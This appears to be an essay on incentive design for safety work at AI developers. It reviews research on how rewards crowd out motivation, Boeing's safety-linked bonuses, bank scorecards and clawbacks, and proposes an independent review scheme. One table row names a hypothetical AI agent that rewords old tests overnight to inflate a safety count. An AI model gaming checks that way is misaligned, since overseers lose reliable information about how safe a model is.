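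If OpenAI had announced in November 2026 that incidents would count in performance reviews, and promised that it wanted only to learn from them, an engineer who believed the company's account of the dismissals might have accepted the promise. One who believed the letter would have expected each report to become evidence against her. OpenAI could be entirely right about the three dismissals and still face this problem. Staff who don't know the reasons for a dismissal have to guess them, and their guesses may be unfavorable even if the company has good legal reasons for keeping the details private.

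A formal rule could also help. Korbak says he learned the reason for his dismissal only in conversation, and an employee can't prepare for a judgement that someone no longer trusts her. If a developer promised in writing that an honest mistake reported within a day would never affect pay or rating, staff could check whether it had kept its word. The EU's code of practice doesn't go that far. Its commitment against retaliation covers people who take concerns to the authorities, so it may not help an engineer whose rating fell because she reported her own mistake to her manager.

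Scoring employees on security can also discourage safety work, which often involves sharing sensitive information with outsiders. Suppose a researcher has a 2% chance of breaking some handling rule each time she sends material to an outside evaluator. After 50 exchanges, the chance that she has broken at least one rule is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A colleague who never talks to evaluators has a perfect security record. If their manager compares the two records without considering the work each person did, the easiest way for the researcher to improve hers is to send the evaluator less.

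## When rewards weaken the wish to work safely

In the 40-hour example, an engineer spent part of each week looking for dangers that nobody had listed, mostly out of conviction. The example assumed that her conviction would stay the same after her company began scoring the rest of her safety work. Many psychologists and some economists think the scoring could crowd out that conviction, and the company would then lose effort it had been getting without rewarding it.

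### Pay that feels like pressure

In 1971 the psychologist Edward Deci gave college students a puzzle called Soma in three sessions. He paid some of them for solving it, but only in the second session. In the third, when everyone could play as they liked, the students who had been paid spent less time on the puzzle than those who hadn't. Deci and Richard Ryan later argued that people are more interested in a task when they feel they chose it and are good at it. A payment that feels like pressure makes the task seem less freely chosen, while praise makes people feel more competent.

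Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999), in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*, combined 128 experiments. Rewards for just taking part in a task reduced people's later interest in it by 0.40 standard deviations, measured by what they chose to do once the reward was gone. Rewards for finishing the task reduced it by 0.36, and rewards for doing it well by 0.28. A fall of 0.40 means that the typical rewarded person showed less interest than about 65% of unrewarded people. When researchers instead asked people how interesting they found the task, the falls were much smaller, at 0.15 for taking part and 0.17 for finishing. A company that relied on a staff survey might therefore miss some of the loss of interest. Positive feedback increased interest on both measures.

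Judy Cameron and David Pierce had reached the opposite conclusion in 1994, from 96 experiments. They found that rewards did not reduce interest overall, except for a small loss when people expected a prize simply for doing the task. They wrote that teachers had "no reason to resist" using incentives in the classroom, a passage that Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001) quote in a reply.

Part of the disagreement was about dull tasks, which Cameron and Pierce had averaged together with interesting ones. Rewards can't reduce an interest that people never had. When Cameron, Pierce and a colleague separated the two kinds of task in 2001, they found that rewards made people more willing to do dull tasks. Rewards reduced interest in interesting tasks when they were tangible, announced in advance and only loosely tied to how well people did. Both sides agree that praise helps and that paying people merely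 to do something interesting can reduce their interest in it. They still disagree about rewards for doing it well, which is the kind a carefully designed safety review would use.

At an AI developer, revoking old access permissions is dull, and paying most engineers to do it would not make them enjoy it less. Working out why a model behaved strangely in a test is interesting, so paying for it is more likely to weaken their interest. A bonus for finishing a training course resembles the rewards that both sides found harmful, though few people take such courses for pleasure.

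These experiments measured interest, usually after a single reward in a single session. Employers care more about performance over several years. *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) examined that question by combining 183 samples from schools, workplaces and sport, covering more than 200,000 people. People who were interested in a task for its own sake performed better, even when incentives were present, with correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.45. But the link between interest and performance was weaker when the incentive depended directly on performance, as with a payment per item, than when it depended on performance only loosely, as with a salary.

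Cerasoli and colleagues also found that incentives predicted how much people did better than motivation did, while motivation better predicted how well they did it. For safety testing, this would mean that bonuses lead engineers to run more tests, while caring about safety leads them to run better ones. These are correlations, mostly between people who also differed in other ways, so they can't show that an engineer would still care about safety after a bonus was introduced.

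Researchers who study pay are generally less worried than psychologists. *Negative Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation: More Smoke Than Fire* (2013) points out that theories differ even on the direction of the effect, and some predict that rewards can increase interest under certain conditions. In a field experiment, Constança Esteves-Sorenson and Robert Broce did not find that pay undermined performance on an enjoyable task. There is also a simpler explanation for some of the earlier results. A student who has just earned money for a puzzle may leave it alone afterwards because playing for free now seems a bad deal, even though he likes it as much as before.

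### A fine that parents treated as a price

Safety work is often a duty rather than a pleasure, and a well-known study of duties took place at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Parents had to collect their children by four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay behind when they were late. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late pickups for four weeks. Six randomly chosen centres then announced a fine of 10 shekels, about what a baby-sitter charged for half an hour, for parents who came more than ten minutes late. Twelve weeks later the centres dropped the fine without explanation.

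| Average late pickups per centre per week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| While the fine applied (weeks 5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After it ended (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

At the centres with the fine, which had about 34 children each, lateness rose from roughly one pickup in 21 to one in nine and stayed high after the fine ended. Most parents still came on time.

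Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say that their data can't rule out either. The first is that the fine gave parents information. The contract didn't cover lateness, so a parent who came late too often could imagine many consequences, including losing the place. Parents learned from the fine that the worst that could happen was a charge of 10 shekels, and they still knew this after the fine was removed. The second explanation is that the fine changed a social norm. Before it, parents saw the teacher who waited as doing them a favour, and they felt they shouldn't take advantage of her. Once there was a fine, they felt entitled to buy as much of her time as they found convenient.

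An AI developer could make either mistake. Suppose an engineer has never skipped a required check before a launch, partly because she doesn't know what would happen to her if she did. Her company then publishes a scoring scheme that deducts five points out of 100 for a missed check. Now that she knows the penalty, she may accept it for a launch that matters to her. If she does this because she has learned that the penalty is small, the company can prevent it by making clear that a serious lapse can still get someone fired. If the scheme has changed how she sees the check, that warning will help less, and dropping the scheme may not restore her old attitude.

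Ten centres and one small fine are a narrow basis for general claims, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have worked. How a fine is designed also seems to matter. A French city that began fining late parents at its municipal centres did not see the same rise in lateness. It had involved parents in a working group, justified the fine by the trouble lateness caused staff, and based the charge on the length of the delay and the family's income. It also kept the power to exclude a child.

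### Small payments

A small reward can also be worse than none. Gneezy and Rustichini (1998), in *Pay Enough*, gave 160 students at the University of Haifa 50 questions from an IQ-style test. Everyone received 60 shekels for coming. One group of 40 heard nothing about further payment, and the other three groups earned 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer.

In the same study, pairs of high-school students collected for charity door to door. One group of 30 pairs heard only about the importance of the cause. The researchers promised a second group of 30 pairs 1% of what they collected and a third 10%, and the researchers paid this money themselves.

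| Payment | Average result |
|---|---|
| Test: nothing per correct answer | 28.4 correct answers |
| Test: 0.1 shekel | 23.1 |
| Test: 1 shekel | 34.7 |
| Test: 3 shekels | 34.1 |
| Collection: no share | 239 shekels |
| Collection: 1% | 154 shekels |
| Collection: 10% | 219 shekels |

In both experiments, the smallest payment produced the worst result. Much of the difference came from people who gave up. Eleven students paid 0.1 shekel answered fewer than 16 questions, compared with six of those who got nothing extra, and nine pairs given a 1% share collected no money, compared with three of the pairs without a share. The evidence that a small payment is worse than none is fairly weak, since in each experiment a gap that large would arise by chance almost one time in ten. The evidence that larger payments work better than small ones is stronger.

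Gneezy and Rustichini then asked other students to act as employers. Of the 53 who could pay a test-taker 0.1 shekel per answer out of their own earnings, 46 did, although the payment would on average have made the test-taker do worse. A manager who confidently adds a token safety bonus may be making the same mistake.

### What staff conclude from an offer of money

People can also take a reward as a sign of what the work is like or what their employer thinks of them. Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, modeled a manager who knows something a worker doesn't, such as how unpleasant a task is or how likely the worker is to succeed. When offered a bonus, the worker wonders why the manager thought it necessary.

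Suppose a new hire thinks there is a 50% chance that reviewing safety reports is miserable work, and she knows that managers offer bonuses for 80% of miserable tasks and 20% of pleasant ones. If her manager offers her a bonus for reviewing reports, she should raise her estimate to 80%. The bonus gives her a reason to do the work, but it also makes her expect to dislike it, and that expectation remains after the bonus stops. Bénabou and Tirole conclude that such rewards can have a weak effect at first and do harm once they end.

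Findings from other fields suggest that rewards can weaken people's own motivation. In programmes to get people to wear seat belts, stop smoking or lose weight, those who received rewards complied better at first but worse in the long run than those who received none. When researchers asked people in Swiss cantons about hosting a nuclear waste store, support fell by half when the question included compensation. People may have taken the offer as a sign that the government thought the site was dangerous, though they may equally have disliked taking money for a civic duty.

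The same model predicts that a bonus will do no damage if the worker learns nothing bad from it. This is the case when the manager has no private knowledge of the task, or when managers are no more likely to offer a bonus if the task is unpleasant or they doubt the worker. If managers mostly offer bonuses for important work, the worker can infer from a bonus that the task is important. Bénabou and Tirole expect the problem to be greater in new occupations than in standardised jobs, because people in new occupations have less experience to go on. By that reasoning, bonuses are more likely to do damage in AI safety work, which is a new occupation.

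Because Microsoft's policy followed the break-ins, an engineer there might have concluded that management no longer trusted her to be careful. But she might also have taken it as a sign that security mattered, since her review already covered other priorities and leaving security out would have suggested that it mattered less.

### Good deeds that colleagues can see

People also do good work partly because they like others to think well of them, and Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, a paper from 2006, show how money can interfere with this. In simplified notation, a person chooses how much of a good deed to do, a, to make this total as large as possible:

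(c + m × y) × a − cost(a) + g × E(c) − h × E(m)

Here c is how much she cares about the cause, m is how much she cares about money, and y is the reward for each unit of the deed. E(c) and E(m) are other people's estimates of c and m, and g and h measure how much those estimates matter to her, which is more when more people are watching. Raising y makes the deed pay better, but it also lowers E(c) and raises E(m), because observers can no longer tell whether she did it for the cause or the money. If g and h are large, raising y can make her less willing to do the deed.

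For example, imagine that 20 of 100 engineers care enough about safety to run an extra test before each launch. Their colleagues see who runs it and can be sure that those engineers care. The company then starts paying engineers to run the test, and 30 others do so for the money. Colleagues who see an engineer run it now have only a 40% chance of being right that she cares. If being known as careful was worth $5,000 to one of the original 20, and that value falls in proportion, she loses $3,000. A $2,000 bonus would leave her with less reason to run the test than before, although the company would get more tests overall. Bénabou and Tirole add that the same applies to self-respect, since people also judge their own motives by what they do.

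Researchers tested the idea on 161 undergraduates at Princeton, who could earn money for a charity by pressing two keys in turn for up to five minutes. Some also earned the same amount for themselves. About half the students had to tell the others in the room afterwards what they had earned and for whom, while the rest kept it private. The results for the American Red Cross, which most students there admired, were as follows.

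| Average pairs of key presses | Charity money only | Money for the student too |
|---|---|---|
| In private | 517 | 737 |
| In public | 900 | 814 |

Money made students work harder when their effort was private, but not when others would hear about it. The average for the second group fell slightly with payment, by an amount that could be chance. These students could have worked faster, since another group offered large cash bonuses averaged 1,290 pairs. A version with exercise bikes at an MIT gym gave a similar but weaker result. In these experiments, paying for visible good deeds was wasteful rather than harmful.

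This suggests that safety rewards do the most good for work that colleagues rarely notice, such as removing old permissions, because an engineer loses no admiration by being rewarded for it. Everyone notices when an engineer asks to postpone a launch, and if that earned her points, some colleagues would suspect she did it for the points.

Praise and awards do not fully solve this problem. Bénabou and Tirole find that when people differ in how much they care about their image, publicity makes observers suspect that good deeds are done for show. After an engineer wins a monthly safety prize, her colleagues may be more sceptical of her next warning.

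### The engineer's forty hours again

The earlier example can show how much crowding out would matter. In the next table, the company's change still raises the pull of counted safety work from 1 to 4, but the pull of uncounted work, which started at 2, varies. As before, k is the value of uncounted work relative to the same hours of counted work.

| Pull of uncounted work after scoring | Shipping hours | Counted safety hours | Uncounted safety hours | Scoring does harm if k exceeds |
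|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (scoring strengthens her conviction) | 15.6 | 15.6 | 8.8 | Never |
| 2 (no change) | 17.8 | 17.8 | 4.4 | 4.35 |
| 1.5 | 18.7 | 18.7 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 1 (conviction halves) | 19.4 | 19.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 0 (conviction disappears) | 20.0 | 20.0 | 0 | 1.1 |

If scoring halves her motivation to do uncounted work, she spends 1.2 hours a week on it, down from 7.6. The scheme then makes the company less safe if an hour of uncounted work does more for safety than about 1.8 hours of counted work. That is much more plausible than the 4.35 hours needed without crowding out, especially if the list is full of minor bugs.

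As her conviction falls, she spends more time on both shipping and the safety work that gets counted. Both numbers on her manager's dashboard improve, so he would see nothing wrong.

The example also suggests that ending the scoring could help distinguish crowding out from the displacement that Holmstrom and Milgrom described. If her conviction is intact, she returns to her original week, with 7.6 hours of uncounted safety work and 1.9 of counted. If her conviction has halved for good, she spends 2.2 hours on each and 35.6 on shipping. Her safety work would then total 4.4 hours, less than half of the 9.5 she did before the scoring began.

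The care that British family doctors recorded also fell below its old trend once the payments stopped. Crowding out could explain some of that fall, but much of it probably happened because doctors stopped recording care they still gave.

The example assumes, with little evidence, that scoring one kind of safety work makes the engineer lose interest in another kind. Gneezy and Rustichini noted in 1998 that the psychological experiments didn't address this, because they measured interest in the same task people had been paid for. If rewards affect only the task they are attached to, scoring the list of flaws would leave her curiosity about the access logs alone, and the pull would stay at 2. If rewards change how she sees safety work in general, as the fine seems to have changed how parents saw the teachers, the lower rows of the table apply. The day-care study gives some support to the second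 view, but only by analogy, because it too measured the behaviour the fine was aimed at.

### Engineers who already care and are already well paid

Many people join AI developers because they worry about the technology, and Anthropic tries to select applicants for that concern, so these companies have a lot to lose if scoring employees on safety weakens it. Nobody has published a measurement of how scoring affected this concern among staff at an AI developer, so any estimate has to come from studies of parents, students and doctors.

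In those studies, the parents and the students collecting for charity went from a setting without money to one with it. An engineer at a leading AI developer already works for money, and her review already rewards shipping. Adding a safety item to that review is therefore less likely to cause a large loss of motivation than the day-care study might suggest, at least for work she regards as part of her job. Such a loss is more plausible for things she does as a favour or as a matter of conscience, such as helping another team with a risky launch or staying late to investigate an odd result.

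A safety item worth $2,000 may be too small to affect an employee with millions in shares, or it may insult her. Gneezy and Rustichini warn that people judge a payment against everything else at stake, so even a sum that isn't small in itself can seem insulting. They give the example of a professor who is offered $200 a month to make up for a smaller office and might have preferred no offer. They expect this to matter more where health or reputation is involved. An engineer who has risked her standing to delay a dangerous launch might likewise be insulted by a review that values the delay at $2,000.

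The safety item is also usually one part of a broad judgement by her manager, as it is at Microsoft, so she can't work out how much a skipped check would count against her. Such a rating is loosely tied to performance, and in Cerasoli and colleagues' data people's own motivation mattered more to performance under incentives of that kind. Cameron and Pierce's results raise some doubt, since they found that motivation fell when a tangible reward depended only loosely on how well people did. A manager can reduce that risk by telling the engineer exactly what she did well, because praise was the one reward that both sides found helpful.

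She may also take the rating as recognition, as the senior managers whom Maslen and Hopkins studied did with their bonuses. Scoring could then strengthen her conviction, as in the top row of the table, but only if she believes the rating. A proud engineer values a good mark from a manager who has read the test report, but she learns nothing from the same mark when all eight people on the team receive it.

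Crowding out is therefore most likely when a company pays a small, published bonus for visible work that people were already doing because they believed in it, especially if the bonus follows a scandal and makes staff feel distrusted. It is least likely when the company pays for dull, invisible chores that hardly anyone was doing. A scheme that ends after a year is a particular risk, because staff will have learned how much money the company thought their care was worth and will no longer be paid it.

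## Which ways of scoring safety do better and which do worse

A company that scores safety has to choose whom to score, what to measure, who judges, and what consequences the score has. Nobody has published a comparison of such designs inside an AI developer, but researchers have tested some of these choices one at a time in banking experiments, on a building site and at nuclear power stations.

### Engineers, teams and executives

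Scoring each engineer separately rewards her for her own work but gives her no reason to help a colleague with a difficult flaw. One employee can't noticeably change a company-wide score like Facebook's, so a score for a small team is a compromise between the two. In the veterans' clinics, only payments to individual doctors produced a significant gain, although the trial couldn't show that individual payments worked better than team payments.

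Interviews at Sweden's nuclear power stations suggest that bonuses work better when tied to team goals. Torbiörn and Mattson (2009), in *Bonussystem och dess inverkan på säkerheten*, a report for the Swedish radiation safety regulator, interviewed five people at each of three plants about their bonuses. They found no sign that the bonuses harmed safety, and some indication that people worked more safely where bonuses depended partly on safety goals. But all three schemes had little effect on motivation. Mattson (2015), in *Promoting safety in organizations*, concluded that group goals seemed to work better than individual or company-wide ones. Bonuses also had more influence when staff understood the goals and saw a close link to their own performance.

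Torbiörn and Mattson acknowledge that 15 interviews can't establish cause and effect. The lack of harm also offers only limited reassurance, because a bonus too weak to change behaviour is probably too weak to damage it. Staff may not notice that safety affects their bonus. Van de Ven (2015), in *Do rewards affect a company's safety performance?*, describes a company with high-risk work where safety formally counted towards performance pay but staff did not experience it that way.

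Executives set budgets and launch dates, so their pay matters more. The nearest evidence concerns pay tied to social and environmental goals. In *Corporate Governance and the Rise of Integrating Corporate Social Responsibility Criteria in Executive Compensation* (2019), Flammer, Hong and Minor studied large American companies that added such goals to executives' pay. Afterwards, these companies started more social and environmental projects, cut their emissions, produced more green inventions and became more valuable. Flammer and colleagues think the goals drew executives' attention to people who matter to a company in the long run but are easy to overlook. But the companies chose when to adopt the goals, so a board newly worried about pollution might have changed the pay formula and cut emissions in the same year, without one causing the other.

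*The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2022) examined chief executives' pay at 100 of the largest American companies. Where pay depended on social goals, those goals usually covered a few concerns of a few groups, and the multitask model predicts that executives will neglect the rest. In almost all cases outsiders couldn't tell whether the goals provided a real incentive or just gave the chief executive more money.

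Flammer and colleagues could be right about the average company while Bebchuk and Tallarita are right that nobody can check a particular one. The second point matters more for AI developers because outsiders can measure a factory's emissions, but few can measure how safe a model is. A board could therefore award full marks for model safety every year with little risk of being contradicted.

### Boeing after the door-panel accident

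In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Boeing workers had opened the panel for repairs and not refitted its bolts. Two months later Boeing told staff that safety and quality would decide most of the bonus in its Commercial Airplanes division.

The Advisors' Blog's *How Boeing’s Proxy Describes Current-Year Compensation Changes* (2024) quotes a company filing on the changes. In 2023 each division's score was 75% financial and 25% operational. For 2024 the operational part rose to 60% at Commercial Airplanes, and in every division it covered only safety and quality. The measures included employee injuries, rework, and "traveled work", meaning jobs left unfinished when a plane moves to the next stage of production. Counting rework and unfinished jobs made sense, given how the panel came loose. But the list also included delivering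 737s built before 2023, which rewards clearing a backlog as much as it rewards quality.

Aviation News Online's *60% of Boeing annual incentive payout to be based on safety* (2024) reports that Boeing staff also had to complete courses on product safety and quality to receive any bonus. Anyone could meet this requirement by attending.

Senior executives also faced a condition on shares due after three years. They would lose a quarter of the payout if Boeing missed an end-of-2024 deadline for two safety tasks, and all of it if Boeing was more than a year late. One task was to set limits that determine when staff must assess the risk before a plane moves on. The other was to design and run a survey on how well staff had absorbed the company's safety system. The shares depended on running the survey, not on its results, so executives gained nothing by pressing staff for flattering answers.

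Boeing's Commercial Airplanes division scored 0% for 2024, and David Calhoun, the former chief executive, received no annual bonus, according to the company's *2025 Investor Update* (2025). The score gave a mechanic little information, despite the appearance of accountability, because it combined financial results with safety and quality in a year when a strike had stopped much of the company's production.

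Boeing's 60% weight on safety and quality lasted one year. For 2025 Boeing adopted a single score for the whole company, 80% financial and 20% operational, and the operational part covered both safety and progress on business plans. Reuters (2025) reported that the score applied to more than 100,000 employees. Boeing said the change was meant to unite the workforce. A mechanic on the 737 line might have concluded instead that safety now mattered less to the company, since safety and quality had dropped from 60% of her division's score to less than 20% of the new one.

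Boeing's *2026 Investor Update* (2026) shows how little the operational part mattered in 2025. That year's score was 131% of target, with 76 points from cash flow, 40 from revenue, none from earnings per share and 15 from safety and business plans together. An employee with a $5,000 target would have earned $6,550, or $5,800 if safety and business plans had scored zero. Boeing kept the single score for 2026.

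Work on the planes does seem to have improved. Boeing reports that unfinished jobs on 737s leaving the factory fell by 75% from March 2024, and that rework on the 737 and 787 fell by 30% in 2025. The bonus can't explain much of this, because some of the progress came after safety's weight in the bonus fell. The US aviation regulator was also limiting how many 737s Boeing could build, and it agreed to raise the limit in late 2025 after Boeing kept a set of production measures within agreed bounds. Boeing therefore had to meet safety measures to sell more planes, which is probably a far stronger incentive than any bonus formula. No AI regulator has comparable power to limit how many people a developer can sell a model to.

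### Watching what people do

Boeing counted injuries among its safety measures, as BP did at Texas City. Watching how people work gives a manager far more information than counting injuries. In half an hour of bricklaying, even careless workers will nearly always avoid injury, but a camera can record dozens of moments when each worker followed or broke a rule.

Lee and Kim (2024), in *Evaluating the effects of safety incentives on worker safety behavior control*, filmed 50 construction workers who each had 30 minutes to lay 60 bricks, three at a time. In each of the 20 rounds, workers were supposed to check their helmet and belt, walk around a hazard on the floor, and hook themselves to the scaffold. One group earned a flat $70 for finishing on time. The others earned $10 plus up to $60 for safety, either gaining a dollar for each safe act or starting with $60 and losing a dollar for each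 lapse. Software classified the workers' movements from the video.

| How safety affected pay | Updates on the worker's own record | Average compliance |
|---|---|---|
| $1 gained per safe act | None | 75.7% |
| $1 lost per lapse | None | 71.1% |
| $1 gained per safe act | Three | 77.6% |
| $1 lost per lapse | Three | 80.8% |

Lee and Kim report that all of these schemes improved on the flat payment. Penalties with three updates did best but also caused more strain. About 35% of the workers on penalties linked their lapses to the pressure they felt, while only 5% of those on rewards mentioned lapses or the deadline. Ten workers then tried an extreme version with an update on every round. They complied 93.2% of the time under rewards but 78.4% under penalties, where compliance fell as the session went on and some workers said the constant reminders made them panic. An AI developer that deducts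 points for lapses on a live dashboard might see the same effects.

The software scored individual workers inaccurately. Six safety engineers who watched the same clips judged that workers had followed the rules 89% of the time, well above the averages in the table. In tests the software missed about one safe act in seven. If its scores had determined the workers' pay, someone who did everything right would have lost around $9 of the $60. The best and worst schemes in the table differ by only about ten points, and each group was small, so the ranking is uncertain.

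The experiment also lasted half an hour, and everyone had just heard its short list of rules. Lee and Kim expect that people could grow used to such rewards over several months. A camera can also recognise only the acts that somebody has defined. Workers had to tap their helmets twice with both hands to pass the helmet check, and they could do that without noticing a cracked strap.

An AI developer can observe some work directly through its computer systems. They can record whether an engineer got a colleague's approval before copying a model's weights, which is better evidence of care than a year without a theft. But the record can't show whether the colleague read the request before approving it, and it contains nothing about dangers that no rule mentions. Direct observation therefore suits routine precautions and is least useful for judging work such as investigating an odd log pattern.

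### Scorecards and minimum standards

Banks have tried two main ways of tying pay to conduct. A balanced scorecard adds up marks for sales and for things like following policy. Under a gateway, an employee who falls below a minimum standard of conduct gets no bonus, however much she sells. *Scorecards, Rankings and Gateways* (Sheedy, Zhang and Steffan, 2019) tested both on 318 finance professionals in Sydney. Compliance meant turning down some profitable deals. The experimenters counted deals exactly but monitored compliance imperfectly. Compliance was significantly worse under both designs than under fixed pay.

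*Submission to APRA's Consultation* attributes the scorecard's weakness to imperfect monitoring, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict. Imperfect monitoring also weakens a gateway. Suppose a banker will earn a $1,000 bonus if she follows the policy and $1,300 if she breaks it, but loses the whole bonus if a check catches her. With a 20% chance of getting caught, breaking the policy pays $1,040 on average. The gateway deters her only if the chance is above about 23%. If she has already broken the policy and expects to fail the gateway, it gives her no reason to be careful for the rest of the year.

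Showing people how they compared with others made them more productive. It did not significantly change how many people always complied, but those who sometimes broke the policy broke it more often. A leaderboard for shipping could plausibly make careless engineers more careless, though a safety leaderboard might work differently because it would rank people on safety rather than deals. People who thought others were complying were more likely to comply themselves, under every type of pay.

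Pay for output also weakened caution in another laboratory study. In *Incentive schemes increase risky behavior in a safety-critical working task*, 59 people learned to start up a simulated wastewater plant and had 48 chances to break a safety rule. Those who earned a bonus or received money up front did so significantly more often than those on continuous pay.

These experiments compare incentive pay with steady pay. An AI developer is unlikely to stop rewarding launches, so it needs to know whether a scorecard works better than rewarding launches alone, which the Sydney result doesn't settle. Scorecards may well be better than rewarding output with no regard to conduct, but worse than not rewarding output at all.

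A company also has to check that its scorecard works as intended. The Australian Banking Association's *Retail Banking Remuneration Review Final Report 2021* (2021) recommends that sales explain less than 33% of the variation in bonuses among people in the same role. It adds that scorecards matter much less when a manager's discretion settles the final rating. An AI developer could run this check on last year's reviews to see how much safety actually counted.

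### Taking a bonus back

Many safety failures emerge long after the bonus is paid. A company can hold back part of the bonus and cancel that part if something goes wrong, which bankers call malus, or demand the return of money already paid, which they call clawback.

*How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?*, by Harris, Mercieca and colleagues, describes an experiment by Bank of England staff and a university researcher. Participants picked investments for an imaginary bank under one of three bonuses: one proportional to the return, one proportional but capped, and one proportional but forfeited if the project failed in the next period. People with the simple proportional bonus took more risk than they had when investing an imaginary inheritance of their own. The cap and the forfeiture both reduced the share of people who chose high-risk investments.

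When the experimenters then made every bonus depend on reaching a high performance target, all three groups took more risk, and the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. The cap also seems to have discouraged effort. Participants could do sums to find better investments, and nearly 20% of the capped group attempted none, compared with 9% of those on the proportional bonus and 7% of those who could forfeit theirs.

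In *Changing risk-taking*, Soane and Aufegger (2024) studied 173 participants under similar schemes. The scheme that could cancel a bonus after a later loss reduced risk-taking when the link between risk and reward was less obvious, but increased it when the link was more obvious. So holding back bonuses doesn't reliably make people cautious.

An executive at an AI developer whose shares are cancelled if a model causes serious harm has a reason to test it properly. But if she also loses her bonus for missing a June launch, she may release it without enough testing. The participants had only small sums at stake and worked on imaginary projects, though, and an executive who could lose millions might be more cautious.

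If only a catastrophe can trigger cancellation, almost every careless executive will keep the money. The trigger also needs to cover conduct that investigators could discover later, such as hiding a bad test result. It should exclude mistakes that people report promptly, because otherwise the threat of losing pay gives them a reason to keep quiet for years. The submission to the Australian regulator argued that success depends on boards being willing to impose serious penalties, and in 2019 it identified no research on whether malus prevents misconduct towards customers.

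Promotion and specific praise avoid some of these problems, since the company has no bonus to take back. A minimum standard is best for requirements that apply to everyone and that anyone can check, such as using secure sign-in, as long as nobody treats passing as evidence of care.

### Who judges

Managers can credit good work that an automatic count would miss, but they tend to rate people too generously or give everyone similar ratings. The submission attributes this partly to managers not wanting to justify low marks to unhappy staff. Managers may also forgive bad conduct in a top seller they want to keep. The submission cites research on favouritism, collusion and extortion in managers' ratings.

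Customers aren't necessarily better judges of a product. When Australia's financial regulator examined advice from banks and others, 86% of customers thought the advice they got was good, but the regulator's assessors rated only 3% of it good. Users of an AI model would be similarly poor judges of whether it could help someone build a weapon.

Surveys of colleagues are useful as long as no money depends on the results. The submission describes medical school applicants who took a personality test and repeated it after admission. Their scores on the qualities that mattered for selection were significantly worse the second time, presumably because they were no longer competing for a place. Staff surveys also often send each employee a personal link, so people suspect their answers can be traced. Boeing says its culture surveys are confidential, and they reached about 80% of staff in 2025, which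 makes them more useful as a source of information than as a score.

How staff see the people judging them also matters. In *When the tension is rising*, 166 engineering students ran a simulated water plant where the forbidden procedure was more productive than the safe one. Their acceptance of the audits, rewards and punishments was important to whether they followed the rules. Mattson found that leadership based on watching for mistakes was associated with slightly worse safety, while leadership that stressed safety itself had the strongest link to safe behaviour.

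### Two schemes for one team

Suppose eight engineers prepare an AI model for release. Under a counting scheme, a fifth of their bonus depends on how many evaluations they run and how few incidents they have. Under a review scheme, a safety group outside the team picks six of their decisions each year, such as accepting a weak test result or delaying a launch. It reads the documents and interviews the people involved. It credits anyone who raised a real problem, even if it later turned out to be harmless, and doesn't mark down honest mistakes reported promptly.

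| What could go wrong | Counting scheme | Review scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Effort moves to scored work | Engineers run more tests and ignore the odd log pattern | Investigating the log pattern can earn credit, if reviewers hear of it |
| A danger grows unseen | The count rises although no test covers the dangerous ability | Reviewers can ask what the tests left out, but only in six cases |
| Staff inflate the score | An agent rewords old tests overnight | Engineers write persuasive memos and raise safe, familiar concerns |
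| Staff stop reporting | Every reported incident costs all eight of them money | Reporting costs nothing, but trivial reports may multiply |
| Rewards weaken conviction | Conscientious engineers see padded tests earn the same as good ones | Informed praise can strengthen conviction, and unfair credit can weaken it |

Under the review scheme, the engineer who exposed the model's weights by mistake would lose nothing by reporting it. But the reviewers shouldn't give her a bonus for reporting it, because paying engineers to report their own mistakes would give them a reason to make some.

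One weakness of the review scheme is that it covers few decisions. If the team makes 100 important decisions in a year and handles ten badly, six picked at random have about a 48% chance of including at least one of the ten. The reviewers could always include the riskiest launch decision and pick the rest at random, but six cases would still be far too few to rank engineers against each other. The results are therefore better suited to crediting good work than to setting everyone's bonus to the nearest percentage point.

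Cost is easier to estimate. If each review takes two people three days, six reviews a year for each of 50 teams will take 1,800 working days. That is about eight full-time reviewers for 400 engineers, plus the engineers' time in interviews. The expense is modest for a large developer, but product teams also want to hire the people who can judge whether a test was any good.

Favouritism is harder to fix. A reviewer may give more credit to a friend, a good writer, or someone who worries about the same risks. Quiet engineers who fix problems before anyone notices could get no credit. Having two reviewers score each case separately would expose some of this, and an engineer could appeal to a third. But all three reviewers might overlook the same risks, particularly in a field where experts disagree about which dangers are real.

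The reviewers have their own incentives. If the company judges them by how many problems they find, they will report minor ones. If product managers have a say in their promotions, the reviewers will learn to be agreeable. If they own shares, they will still have an interest in an early launch even on a fixed salary.

An outside auditor could examine a few of the same cases each year without seeing the reviewers' verdicts. If the company hires the auditor, it can replace one whose findings are inconvenient. The audit would be more credible if neither executives nor product managers could dismiss the auditor, and if the auditor reported disagreements directly to the board.
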